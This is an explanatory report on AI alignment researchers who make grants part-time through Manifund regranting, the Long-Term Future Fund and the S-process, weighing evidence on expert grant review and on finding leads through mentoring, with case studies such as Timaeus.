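# Alignment researchers who also make grants part-time

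## Who combines alignment research with grantmaking, and how

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Outside the AI companies, philanthropic donors pay for much of it. Most of their money goes through foundations with full-time staff, but some goes through people with other jobs, including a few alignment researchers. One of these researchers, Neel Nanda, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to work out from a neural network's internal activity how it produces its answers. He also holds a budget at Manifund, a platform through which donors give individuals, called regrantors, money to grant on their own judgement.

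Neel Nanda's Manifund page shows that his budget has received two deposits of $250,000, one of $100,000 and several smaller sums since 2024. By the autumn of 2026 he had given away about $587,000, a third of it to Forethought, a group that studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI. Most of his grants are small, with a median of $7,900 excluding nine token gifts of $100 or less. They include $55,000 for four to six months of one project's independent research, $16,047 for computing time for four trainees at MATS (a programme in which established researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety), and $1,000 towards a paper on planning in language models.

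### From first lead to follow-up

Grantmakers learn of possible grants through applications, tips from colleagues, and proposals on public websites. Sometimes they approach a potential grantee first. Nanda wrote in his published note on the Forethought grant that he had asked the group to apply.

The grantmaker then has to find out who the people are, what they would do with the money, how much they need and whether someone else would fund them anyway. A grant is counterfactual if the work would not have happened without it, or would have happened later. Manifund steers its regrantors towards small, local and urgent cases because those grants are more likely to be counterfactual. An organisation that has already raised more than $1 million probably has a fundraising team and is known to large funders, so a regrantor adds little by finding it.

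After choosing an amount, the regrantor writes up the reasons for the grant. Manifund publishes them with the names and the sum, checks that the grant is legally eligible and sends the money, at best within a week of the recommendation. The regrantor may then offer feedback, introductions or a second grant. Joel Becker was at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, when he became a 2025 regrantor. In April 2026 he gave $150,000 in two payments to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney. In his note, he updates an earlier assessment of its founder and credits his colleagues with much of the new one.

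### How much one person can decide alone

The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and closed in August 2026, pooled donations, and a small team of fund managers decided on applications. Managers had no separate budgets, so they could fund an applicant only with the team's support. In April 2021, the fund's *May 2021* report (2021) listed 27 grants since the previous November, worth $1.65 million, under a team that included Asya Bergal as chair and Adam Gleave. The volume later grew to 100 to 200 grants and $5–6 million a year through 2024, with typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

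Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, set out to avoid that kind of committee review. Each of its 2025 regrantors received at least $100,000 and could commit it without a colleague's consent. The programme rules set few limits. Manifund may veto a grant for any reason but defers strongly to the regrantor, and it forbids donations to political campaigns. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though Manifund scrutinises those grants more closely before sending the money. Regrantors do not own their budgets and cannot withdraw the money for themselves.

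Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI, began making grants from his own money in 2026. According to Manifund, he asked Chen for help with the logistics of "microgranting", as he called it, sent over a document to review and opened the programme the same day. He soon made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical AI safety work. In his call for proposals, he asked for ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and said he was "ruling thinkers in not out". A person who gives this way doesn't have to persuade a committee or a donor, but is limited by their own means. Manifund has suggested a mixed version in which employees of AI companies would pay for part of their own regranting budgets.

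### The S-process

The fourth arrangement, called the S-process, divides the decision between people who judge projects and people who own the money. The S stands for simulation, because participants can try out many ways of delegating money before anyone commits to one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used the process since 2019, mainly to distribute the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, uses a version of it.

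Each evaluator (the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls them "recommenders") reads applications and states how much each successive dollar to a project would be worth. This marginal value function usually falls, since the first dollars tend to pay for the most valuable part of the work. Software then takes the evaluators in turn and gives each one's next dollars to the project where that evaluator values them most, given what everyone has already put in.

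Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $150,000 each to allocate in steps of $50,000, and rate three projects as follows.

| | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on project X | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ana on project Y | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana on project Z | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on project X | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben on project Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on project Z | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Ana gives the first $50,000 to X, which she values at 10, and Ben gives the next $50,000 to Z, which he values at 9. Ana then chooses Y (8), because a second $50,000 for X is worth only 6 to her. Ben gives a second $50,000 to Z (6), and Ana gives a second $50,000 to X. On his last turn, Ben gives X a third $50,000, which he values at 4, because a third for Z is worth only 3 to him. In total, X receives $150,000, Y $50,000 and Z $100,000. Y is funded even though Ben thinks it is worthless, because he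 can decline to support it but cannot block it.

The example also shows that an evaluator can gain by misreporting her ratings. Ana knows that Ben likes X. If she pretends that its second $50,000 is worth 2 to her instead of 6, the software moves her last turn to Y and leaves Ben to pay for X. Each project then gets $100,000. By Ana's true ratings, this outcome is worth 28 points to her, up from 27 when she was honest, while Ben drops from 31 to 27. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served in four Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds, concedes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators can game the system to some extent, but says nobody can do it without being obvious. That is plausible where evaluators argue over the same applications and come back year after year, but it would be less so among strangers.

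Funders on Lightcone Commons rank evaluators much as evaluators rank projects, following one evaluator's recommendations until the next dollar seems better spent on another's. They can also fund projects directly. When two funders want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one would give up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. With total budgets of $2 million and $1 million, they would pay about $67,000 and $33,000 of the shared part. No grant is final until every funder has approved the allocation.

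Evaluators have no formal power to make grants alone, but they can have far more influence than a regrantor. In its main 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.13 million in funding on the advice of twelve recommenders. That averages more than $5 million each, though the funders did not follow them all equally. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons also earn a fee, normally 2 percent of the money given on their advice.

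The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons also give individuals budgets for urgent grants. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people have $400,000 to $500,000 each for "speculation grants". Lightcone Commons has "direct grantors", who can fund a project immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also backs it, the first $10,000 of the round's money refills the grantor's budget. Grantors can therefore keep spending the same money as long as later rounds back their choices. Otherwise they run out, unless a funder gives them more.

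Lightcone Commons initially expected its first round to distribute $15–25 million, and later about $45 million. It had published no results as of 1 November 2026, but by mid-November it had announced that the grants were decided and published a report on the round.

### How many of them are working researchers

People in these programmes are often loosely called researchers or experts. Here, "working researchers" means those whose main job is to do alignment research or lead it directly, since the arguments about technical judgement and lost research time apply most directly to them. Nanda, Gao and Evan Hubinger are all working researchers. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, and he made early Manifund grants to the research organisations Timaeus and Apollo Research.

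Alignment researchers are a minority among regrantors. In 2026 Manifund published a list of 34 people it would like as regrantors, not all of whom had agreed. Going by the job descriptions, four are clearly working researchers: Nanda; Hubinger; Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic; and Joseph Bloom, who leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Another five are hard to classify. Joel Becker and Catherine Olsson work at Anthropic in roles the list does not describe, and Richard Ngo, Dmitrii Volkov and the pseudonymous Janus think and write about AI more or less independently. Researchers therefore make up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the list.

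Most of the others run organisations, invest, write or work on policy. Ryan Kidd is chief executive of MATS, Leopold Aschenbrenner founded the investment firm Situational Awareness, and Jordan Schneider founded the publication ChinaTalk. People such as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who head organisations that do alignment research, are borderline cases and would count under a looser definition. Manifund has at times preferred people who work close to the research but don't do it themselves. In its criteria for 2025, it noted that it helps if regrantors already find leads through their daily work, for example because they are "more of a manager than a researcher".

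In this programme, however, working researchers directed a larger share of the money than their number suggests. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists each grant in the cycle that ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Nanda gave about $448,000 and Perez $110,000, so two of the fourteen people who made grants directed more than a quarter of the $2 million that went out, although $300,000 of their total went to Forethought alone.

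Working researchers are even rarer among the evaluators of Lightcone Commons. The fifteen confirmed by November 2026 include writers (Mowshowitz, Scott Alexander), heads of organisations (Habryka, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and people who run grant funds (Caleb Parikh, Lowe Lundin). They also include Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest alignment researchers. In July Habryka had also named people he hoped to recruit, including Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, but neither was among the fifteen.

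### The sums involved

Between 2023 and June 2026, 22 Manifund regrantors made 331 grants to 201 projects. The grants totaled $5.1 million and averaged about $15,000. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and financed mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, made $409 million in AI safety grants in 2025, and expects it to make $1 billion in 2026. At the estimated 2025 rate, Coefficient Giving grants more in five days than the regrantors did in the whole period. The 2025 figure is approximate because it includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and because some grants never appear in the public database.

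The S-process comes closer, with roughly $109 million combined across the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and the expected total of the first Lightcone Commons round. But working researchers are hardest to find there, at least on the Lightcone Commons side. Researchers with their own budgets typically decide whether to give a student a few thousand dollars for computing time, or whether to keep a small group going for another few months.

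## Technical judgement of research proposals

A researcher who reads a request for computing time or six months' salary has to decide whether the research question is still open, whether the proposed method could answer it, whether the applicant can do the work, and whether the result would matter for making AI systems safe. Technical judgement is the ability to do this well from a proposal, some reading and perhaps a conversation. A proposal can fail on any of these points. For example, a careful experiment may repeat published work, or the test proposed for a new question may give the same result whatever the truth is.

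### One grant and the reasons for it

In early 2021 Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended a grant of $3,273 to David Reber. Reber wanted to build a working version of an AI agent that Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter had described mathematically. The agent is "pessimistic", meaning that it plans for the worst case among the models of the world it considers plausible, which should make it cautious in unfamiliar situations.

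Hubinger expressed mixed feelings about the project in the reasons that the Long-Term Future Fund published. He suspected that the agent's mathematical guarantees would not hold in deep learning, because developers cannot determine what kind of agent they get just by choosing the training data, the environment and the measure of error. He still thought the theory could help researchers understand which agent designs are possible. To raise the objection about deep learning without help, a grantmaker needs to know both what the proof assumes and how neural networks behave in training.

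But Hubinger approved the grant for other reasons. Cohen had a good record, would work directly with Reber and was enthusiastic about the project. Reber would learn from it and might go on to theoretical work that Hubinger found more exciting. The grant was also small. A careful generalist could have learnt most of this by calling Cohen and reading his list of publications, though they would have needed help judging whether the publications were any good. Hubinger argued that funders should give researchers with strong records "a sort of tenure", supporting them even when their current idea is unconvincing.

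Hubinger's own judgement counted for more in a $2,491 grant to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who wanted to write about how altruism evolved in humans and what this might teach alignment researchers. None of the managers knew much about Carauleanu, and he had little record in AI safety. Hubinger liked the idea because evolution is the only known case of a simpler optimisation process producing human-level intelligence, and he thought it important to learn how it also produced concern for others. He took the choice of topic as a sign of good research taste. He also spoke to Carauleanu and knew his collaborator, but a generalist would have had little evidence beyond that. Research experience therefore probably helps grantmakers most when applicants have no record yet, and many of these applicants ask for sums small enough for one regrantor to cover.

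### The case for using researchers

In September 2023 Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, answered a public question about what its next chair should be like. He put deep technical knowledge first, particularly knowledge of alignment. His understanding was that new scientific fields have historically done best when their funders are good at the science, though the funders need not be leading scientists. Otherwise, he said, mediocre scientists or non-technical people set the research agenda through the grants they choose. Zhang added that he had not studied this history himself.

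To get from there to a case for working researchers, one has to accept four premises:

1. Alignment proposals are hard to judge from outside.
2. Doing research builds the judgement needed to assess them.
3. That judgement fades when people stop doing research.
4. Better technical judgement leads to better grants.

Without the premise about fading, the argument equally supports having a former researcher make grants full-time. The fund was looking for a full-time chair when Zhang gave his answer.

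Outsiders probably struggle to judge technical research. When Adam Gleave assessed a $60,000 request from Adam Shimi, who was moving into alignment from distributed computing, he did not know that field well enough to judge Shimi's earlier papers. He looked at their citations (six in total) and the standing of the conferences, but relied mainly on Shimi's newer writing about AI. Gleave is an alignment researcher, but outside his own area he had to use the same signals as a generalist. Some alignment research is just as hard for outsiders to judge. Oliver Habryka, who runs an organisation rather than doing research, once recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work after engaging relatively little with its central ideas. He relied largely on positive references and her contributions to other discussions.

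Research may also build judgement. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) summarises psychological work on many occupations, which finds that long practice lets experts notice details and patterns that others miss, often without conscious effort. Some of this knowledge rarely appears in papers. When Hubinger considered paying for two research engineers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he knew from software projects that a bad engineer can be worse than none, because colleagues have to work with the resulting code. He worried less here because the engineers would work mostly on their own.

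Researchers learn more from practice about which experiments will work than about which research agendas matter, though. They find out within weeks or months whether an experiment worked. Nobody yet knows which of today's agendas will help with far more capable systems, so researchers have had little chance to learn from their mistakes in choosing them.

The premise that technical judgement fades after someone leaves research has the least evidence behind it. Knowledge of which questions are open and which methods have worked less well than hoped probably goes out of date quickly in a field that moves this fast, but the habit of noticing a missing control experiment probably lasts much longer. A full-time grantmaker can keep up by reading papers and proposals, but working researchers also hear about failures that nobody publishes. This suggests that working researchers have a modest advantage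 over a grantmaker who left research last year, and a larger one over a grantmaker who left ten years ago.

Grantmakers can also ask outsiders for technical judgement. Before the Long-Term Future Fund gave $33,000 to an anonymous alignment researcher, it asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI to look at the grant. He thought it looked "pretty solid".

### Experts as reviewers

It is hard to test whether better judgement leads to better grants, because nobody can observe a proposal's true quality. The closest evidence comes from medical research. Boudreau and colleagues altered a real grant competition at an American medical school, which asked for research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and drew 150 proposals. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers from the school, only some of whom had published on such diseases. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to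 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores in total. Evaluators and applicants did not know each other's identities.

The team measured how close each evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's papers. Closer evaluators gave lower scores, with a gap of about 0.9 to 1.1 points between the closest and the most distant, depending on the statistical model. That gap is large, because scores typically varied by only 1.7 points once the team adjusted for differences between proposals and each evaluator's general strictness. When the team ranked the proposals using only their closest evaluators' scores, proposals moved an average of 32 places out of 150.

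Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more flaws. They found little sign of self-interest. Evaluators were not especially harsh towards the proposals nearest their own work, or towards close proposals that were also novel and might have threatened it. In contrast, Danielle Li's study of real review committees, which knew who the applicants were, found that they favoured related work. Boudreau's team also found hints that the closest experts drew finer distinctions among the strongest proposals, but they had no measure of true quality and so could not show that these experts chose better projects. A grantmaker can still learn that a 6 from a specialist may mean the same as a 7 from someone in a neighbouring field.

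The evaluators also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which the team identified by pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Slightly novel proposals scored better, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth. Evaluators with expertise close to a proposal's topic penalised novelty about as much as those with more distant expertise. The experiment does not rule out that very novel projects turn out worse on average.

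Experts can reach different verdicts on the same proposal. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. They compared the scores and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to 25 real applications and found no agreement about quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in the score they gave for a given number of weaknesses.

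Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels settled on different scores. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

These numbers make reviewers look worse than they are. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded every one of the applications, some straight away and others after revision. The reviewers were therefore trying to separate good proposals from excellent ones. A simple formula shows why this matters:

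reliability = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance between reviewers)

Suppose that the quality of proposals has a standard deviation of 1 point, and so do different reviewers' scores for the same proposal. Reliability is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5. If the proposals are all good and their quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, reliability with the same reviewers falls to 0.09 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.08.

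Agreement tends to be higher where funders judge their ordinary mix of applications, but it is still modest. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites average agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed NIH proposals, half of which had never received funding, and they also agreed little.

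Expertise does not seem to resolve disagreement between reviewers. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82 percent of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35 percent for the top-scoring ones. More and less expert pairs agreed about equally often. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. They tested several factors, including reviewers' expertise and experience, and most of the effects they found were small.

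Two reviewers may agree because they share a mistake, or disagree because each noticed something the other missed, so their level of agreement doesn't measure their accuracy. Studies of what happened after funding test accuracy more directly. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants, in which grants with worse review scores tended to have fewer citations and patents. A reanalysis found that this held mainly for the top 2 percent of scores. Between the top 2 and top 20 percent, scores were barely better than chance at distinguishing more successful grants from less successful ones. The NIH's cutoff usually falls within that range, between 10 and 20 percent.

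This research only partly supports the premise that technical judgement improves grants. Experts can probably reject flawed proposals and recognise a few outstanding ones, but they are poor at ranking the many decent proposals in between. That suits a regrantor who needs to find a few excellent projects better than a fund that has to choose a cutoff among hundreds of applications.

### Judging work without settled standards

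Alignment researchers' verdicts on proposals probably vary at least as much as those of medical researchers, who share many methods and standards of proof, because alignment researchers disagree even about what the main problem is. Linch Zhang wrote that some Long-Term Future Fund managers were excited by research projects that others thought useless for reducing the danger. Daniel Eth, another manager, saw more disagreement over governance, outreach and forecasting than over technical research, which suggests that technical knowledge gives managers at least some common ground.

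An applicant's chances could therefore depend on who read the application. In the same 2023 discussion, Habryka said that a single manager evaluated most applications before the chair checked them, while Zhang said that two or three people usually rated each one. Regranting depends even more on one person's opinion, but an applicant rejected by one regrantor can try another.

Boudreau and colleagues compared specialists with accomplished researchers in neighbouring fields and included no laypeople, so their results are more relevant to whether an interpretability researcher should judge a mathematical proposal than to whether researchers make better grantmakers than generalists. The penalty for novelty is especially concerning in alignment, which has few established methods and where good ideas may look strange at first. Hubinger's "tenure" is one remedy, because it lets a strong record outweigh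 a reviewer's doubts, but it doesn't help newcomers.

### Founders, budgets and policy

A grant can also fail for reasons that have little to do with research. When Eth assessed a $135,000 request from the Legal Priorities Project, an academic legal research group, he wrote that as a researcher he trusted his judgement less on operations than on research. For the operations hire, he relied on the candidate's experience and the organisation's desire to hire him. When Habryka considered an earlier grant to AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research together, he worried most that a personal conflict might get out of hand. Skill at designing experiments does not help much with predicting such conflicts, or with judging whether a founder can hire well and stay within a budget.

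Other decisions depend on knowing how funding works. Gleave is often reluctant to pay for PhDs because universities, governments and supervisors already fund most strong candidates, so those who apply to a small fund tend to be people other funders have turned down. He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000. Elders was ineligible for most other funding and had offers from Oxford and Cambridge, among others. A generalist who knew the rules for student funding could have reasoned the same way.

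Judging policy work requires yet another kind of knowledge. Eth doubted that principled academic arguments often change policy, even when politicians cite them, but doing alignment research doesn't give anyone special insight into whether they do. Technical expertise is also of limited use in judging some of the largest grants by working researchers, such as Neel Nanda's knowledge of what happens inside neural networks when the grant is for Forethought's work.

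## Finding grants through research and mentoring

A grantmaker can judge only the proposals they hear about. Grantmakers call the people and projects that reach them dealflow, a term from venture capital. An expert with few leads can only pick the best of a weak set, while a well-connected grantmaker with poor judgement may fund the weaker projects in a strong set.

### How research work produces leads

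Supervision is the most direct route. A MATS mentor works with a few newcomers for ten weeks, sometimes with a four-month extension, and learns what each wants to do next and whether anyone will pay for it. Neel Nanda's grants on Manifund include $19,200 for a project from his own group of MATS trainees. Manifund would rather see Evan Hubinger fund his own little-known mentees than fund MATS itself, though such grants create conflicts of interest.

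Researchers also find promising groups by reading work they need for their own research. Ethan Perez told Manifund that Forethought had drawn his attention to areas of safety research that he and some collaborators had not considered. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, Tristan Hume, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, helped fund Apollo Research in 2023 partly because two of its founders had published work that Anthropic built on. He had also met them both. A researcher who comments on drafts may spot such people before they have published anything.

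Some leads come from sharing an office. Kidd, then co-director of MATS, said shared workspaces had helped produce both METR and Apollo. METR grew out of a group at the Constellation office in Berkeley, and Apollo started in the MATS office in London. Other leads come from colleagues. Hubinger wrote on Manifund that someone he trusted had recommended Lawrence Chan's independent alignment research to him, and that he then encouraged Chan to post a proposal.

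Finally, researchers hear when someone is running out of money and has started applying for other jobs. That person may never write a proposal, so a fund that waits for applications could miss them.

### What a mentor knows about an applicant

Applicants describe themselves, so almost all of them come across as capable people with sensible plans. References help, but applicants choose those too. A mentor has seen how the person reacts when an experiment fails or a colleague finds a mistake. When Kidd explained why he had backed Jesse Hoogland, a former MATS trainee, he mentioned that Hoogland had responded well to criticism and taken an interest in other trainees' projects, both of which would be hard to establish in an application form.

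In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written for Manifund, Jesse Richardson argues that regranting works best when it uses this private information. Donors can find out for themselves that Hubinger is a good researcher and fund his work on that basis. If they give him a budget for grants, they also benefit from what he knows about other people.

Private knowledge also helps against adverse selection, the problem Adam Gleave saw with PhD applicants whom other funders had already turned down. Nanda considered this risk before giving $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine Asterisk. He decided that other funders had merely overlooked the project.

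A mentor's approval is informative only if the mentor is willing to withhold it. Suppose a fifth of the people with equally good applications would do excellent work, and a mentor approves of 80 percent of that fifth and 20 percent of the rest. The mentor's approval then raises the chance that an applicant is excellent from 20 to 50 percent. If the mentor is loyal to former trainees and approves of half of the rest, the chance rises only to about 29 percent.

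### The Timaeus grant

Manifund's most prominent example of an early grant is the one that launched Timaeus. In 2023 Hoogland and three colleagues proposed on Manifund a six-month study of "developmental interpretability". They thought that neural networks go through abrupt changes during training, called phase transitions, and that researchers could understand the structures inside a network by studying how those structures form. The team drew on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how such models learn. They planned to look for phase transitions in a range of models and to finish with a clear idea of whether the approach was worth pursuing.

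The regrantors Hubinger, Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave them a total of $143,200. Hubinger, the only working researcher of the four, had mentored Hoogland at MATS in the winter of 2022–23. Abramovitch ran a cryptocurrency fund, and Weinberg was the programmer who built Manifund's website.

The proposal does not seem to have been found through mentoring, however. Hoogland posted it through Manifund's open call for applications. Weinberg liked it and offered to add 10 percent to what other regrantors gave, and Hubinger accepted. The largest donation listed on Hoogland's Manifund page is $100,000. It was probably Hubinger's, because the next one was for $10,000, which is 10 percent of that amount.

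Hubinger's knowledge of Hoogland mattered more for judging the proposal, and it influenced other people's grants as well as his own. Kidd had read several of the team's posts and watched their talks, but admitted he still did not fully understand the research direction. He gave $20,000 anyway, citing his own impression of Hoogland and endorsements from Hubinger and others. The team had told him it needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant, and larger funders seemed slower or more reluctant.

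Timaeus received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund later that autumn, and grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 it announced it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Coefficient Giving then gave Resolution $160 million, which Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes as its largest AI safety grant ever.

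### Was it a 53-fold return?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup and the regrantors its first investors. It credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's grant and divides that by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

0.20 × $160,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

By this calculation, the regrantors' $143,000 had grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme had given away. The calculation treats all donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year.

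Small changes in the method change the result a lot. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the money depends on hiring and on the organisation's computing needs. Counting only the guaranteed $108 million lowers the return to 36-fold and the stake to just under $5.2 million, so the grant no longer pays for the programme by itself. New investors in a startup also dilute the earlier ones. If Timaeus had sold 20 percent of itself each year, the three rounds after 2023 would have cut the first investors' stake by almost half, and the 53-fold return to about 27-fold.

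Manifund's 20 percent could also be too low, since four of Resolution's seven listed founders came from Timaeus. But Geoffrey Irving, who leads the new organisation, came from the UK's AI Security Institute, and nobody can say how much Coefficient Giving would have offered either group alone.

A more basic problem is that the $160 million is research funding, so the calculation would give the same answer even if Resolution never discovered anything. A large grant from a careful funder is some evidence that the earlier work was good, but the work itself is better evidence. Hoogland reported that the main predictions of developmental interpretability had held up in several settings, and that the next task was to make the research useful for alignment.

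The follow-up had more mixed results. Hoogland asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 for four further projects and raised $80,680, although other funders later covered much of the gap. In his final report, Hoogland (2026) describes two papers from the project on deceptive alignment and another that used some ideas from the project on evaluations. The team did not build its proposed detector for hidden backdoors, though other researchers succeeded with a related method, and it never started the fourth project. This is a respectable record, but it gives no reason to think that the first grant was worth 53 times its cost.

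Manifund also chose the example after seeing how it had turned out. For its 2026 appeal to donors, which repeats the 53-fold figure, Manifund had the AI model Claude rank its past grants in hindsight and presented six of the top eight. These successes do not show that researchers find such grants more often than other people do, though it makes sense to look at them, since a few great successes can justify a programme in which most grants achieve little. Working researchers took part in three of the six (Timaeus, Apollo and the newsletter ChinaTalk), or four counting Dan Hendrycks, a researcher who also heads the Center for AI Safety and who gave $190,000 for a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge. Abramovitch and Austin Chen, neither of them a researcher, made the early grants to Joseph Bloom and to Neuronpedia, whose interpretability tools are now widely used.

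Other funders might also have funded Timaeus. When the team posted its proposal, it had already sent similar requests to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Richardson thinks the later money would probably have come anyway. Hoogland says the grant let the team start months earlier, and he is "pretty sure" the regrantors' public support helped it raise money afterwards. The earlier start and the useful endorsement seem a good result for $143,200, but they are much less than everything Timaeus went on to do.

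### Joel Becker's leads

Joel Becker expected to find grants through his contacts when he became a Manifund regrantor in 2023. (He dates the round to 2022 in his retrospective, but this must be a slip, since Manifund started in 2023 and dates one of the grants to October of that year.) He was not yet at METR and claimed no serious expertise in any one area, but he had an unusually large professional network and thought he had become good at choosing people while running a fellowship programme.

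He was, as he put it, "pretty wrong" about this advantage. His eight grants totaled about $51,000. Only one came from asking his network for recommendations, and the person who recommended it had already funded the same grantee. Only one other came from private knowledge that he would have had even if he weren't a regrantor.

Becker offers three tentative explanations. He suspects that in-person conversations matter more than the size of a network, and 2023 was an unusually solitary year for him. His $50,000 budget was too small for some of the best leads, such as a talented person who ought to start an organisation. And the people he asked were not in the habit of looking for things to fund.

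If the first explanation is right, it favours working researchers, because mentors and people in shared offices have these conversations anyway. The third explanation affects whether researchers need budgets at all, since they could pass their leads to a full-time grantmaker, as some do. In 2026 Hoogland recommended a former employee's project to the donor JueYan Zhang, who funded it. Hoogland published his reasons and doubts, and disclosed that he had employed the applicant. But if most people only think to look for leads once they have money to give, a fund that relies on tips will miss some leads.

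Becker's grant based on private knowledge went to Robert Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Long had ideas for experiments and good connections at AI companies, but wasn't sure whether to ask the companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker gave him $7,200, enough to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

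As with Timaeus, Long's later success doesn't prove that the grant caused it. He might have founded Eleos after taking a job, or after five weeks of looking for one. But there is stronger evidence that the grant made a difference at the time, since Becker says Long would not have asked for funding without him. Long's grant was about a twentieth the size of Timaeus's.

Becker expects regrantors to run out of leads sooner than a central fund would, so that their first few grants make them look better than they are. Manifund recommends its programme on similar grounds, arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Both points suggest giving small budgets to many people and being cautious about raising a budget because of a few early successes.

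### People outside the circle

Grantmakers who find candidates through mentoring and shared offices mostly find people who already have a mentor or office space. Kidd expected MATS to accept only 3 to 5 percent of its 1,220 applicants for the summer of 2024, or roughly 40 to 60 people. A mentor who funds former trainees therefore gives a second advantage to people MATS had already accepted, and does not help equally good applicants it narrowly rejected.

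Some grantees go on to distribute money themselves. Several of Manifund's 2025 regrantors, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, had earlier been its grantees. Resolution also has a small regranting budget as part of its $160 million. It makes sense to trust people who have done well with a grant, but their contacts probably overlap with their funders'.

When Asya Bergal stepped down as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, a former fund manager explained publicly why they had not rejoined. They had become sceptical of an arrangement that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with relatively little supervision. They wanted the fund to hire full-time managers and recruit from a wider pool, even if that meant choosing people with less expertise.

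Manifund faced a similar complaint at its launch. An anonymous commenter on the announcement asked whether the founders were choosing regrantors from people they knew and liked, and pointed to Weinberg, who was married to Chen. Chen answered that both of them had $50,000 budgets mainly to test their own website. Weinberg replied that she had been uncomfortable with the idea and agreed it looked bad, but thought her grants were better than leaving the money in a bank account. She was soon among the first supporters of Timaeus, so a budget she received through a personal connection helped pay for what Manifund now considers one of its best grants.

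One remedy is to let anyone apply. Timaeus reached the regrantors this way, even though one of them already knew its founder. Under Bergal, the Long-Term Future Fund began accepting applications at any time instead of in three rounds a year, and applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. Bergal believes this brought in good projects that other funders never saw. But the former manager was criticizing this same fund, which suggests that open applications are not enough. A busy manager may still find it easier to trust an applicant whose mentor they know.

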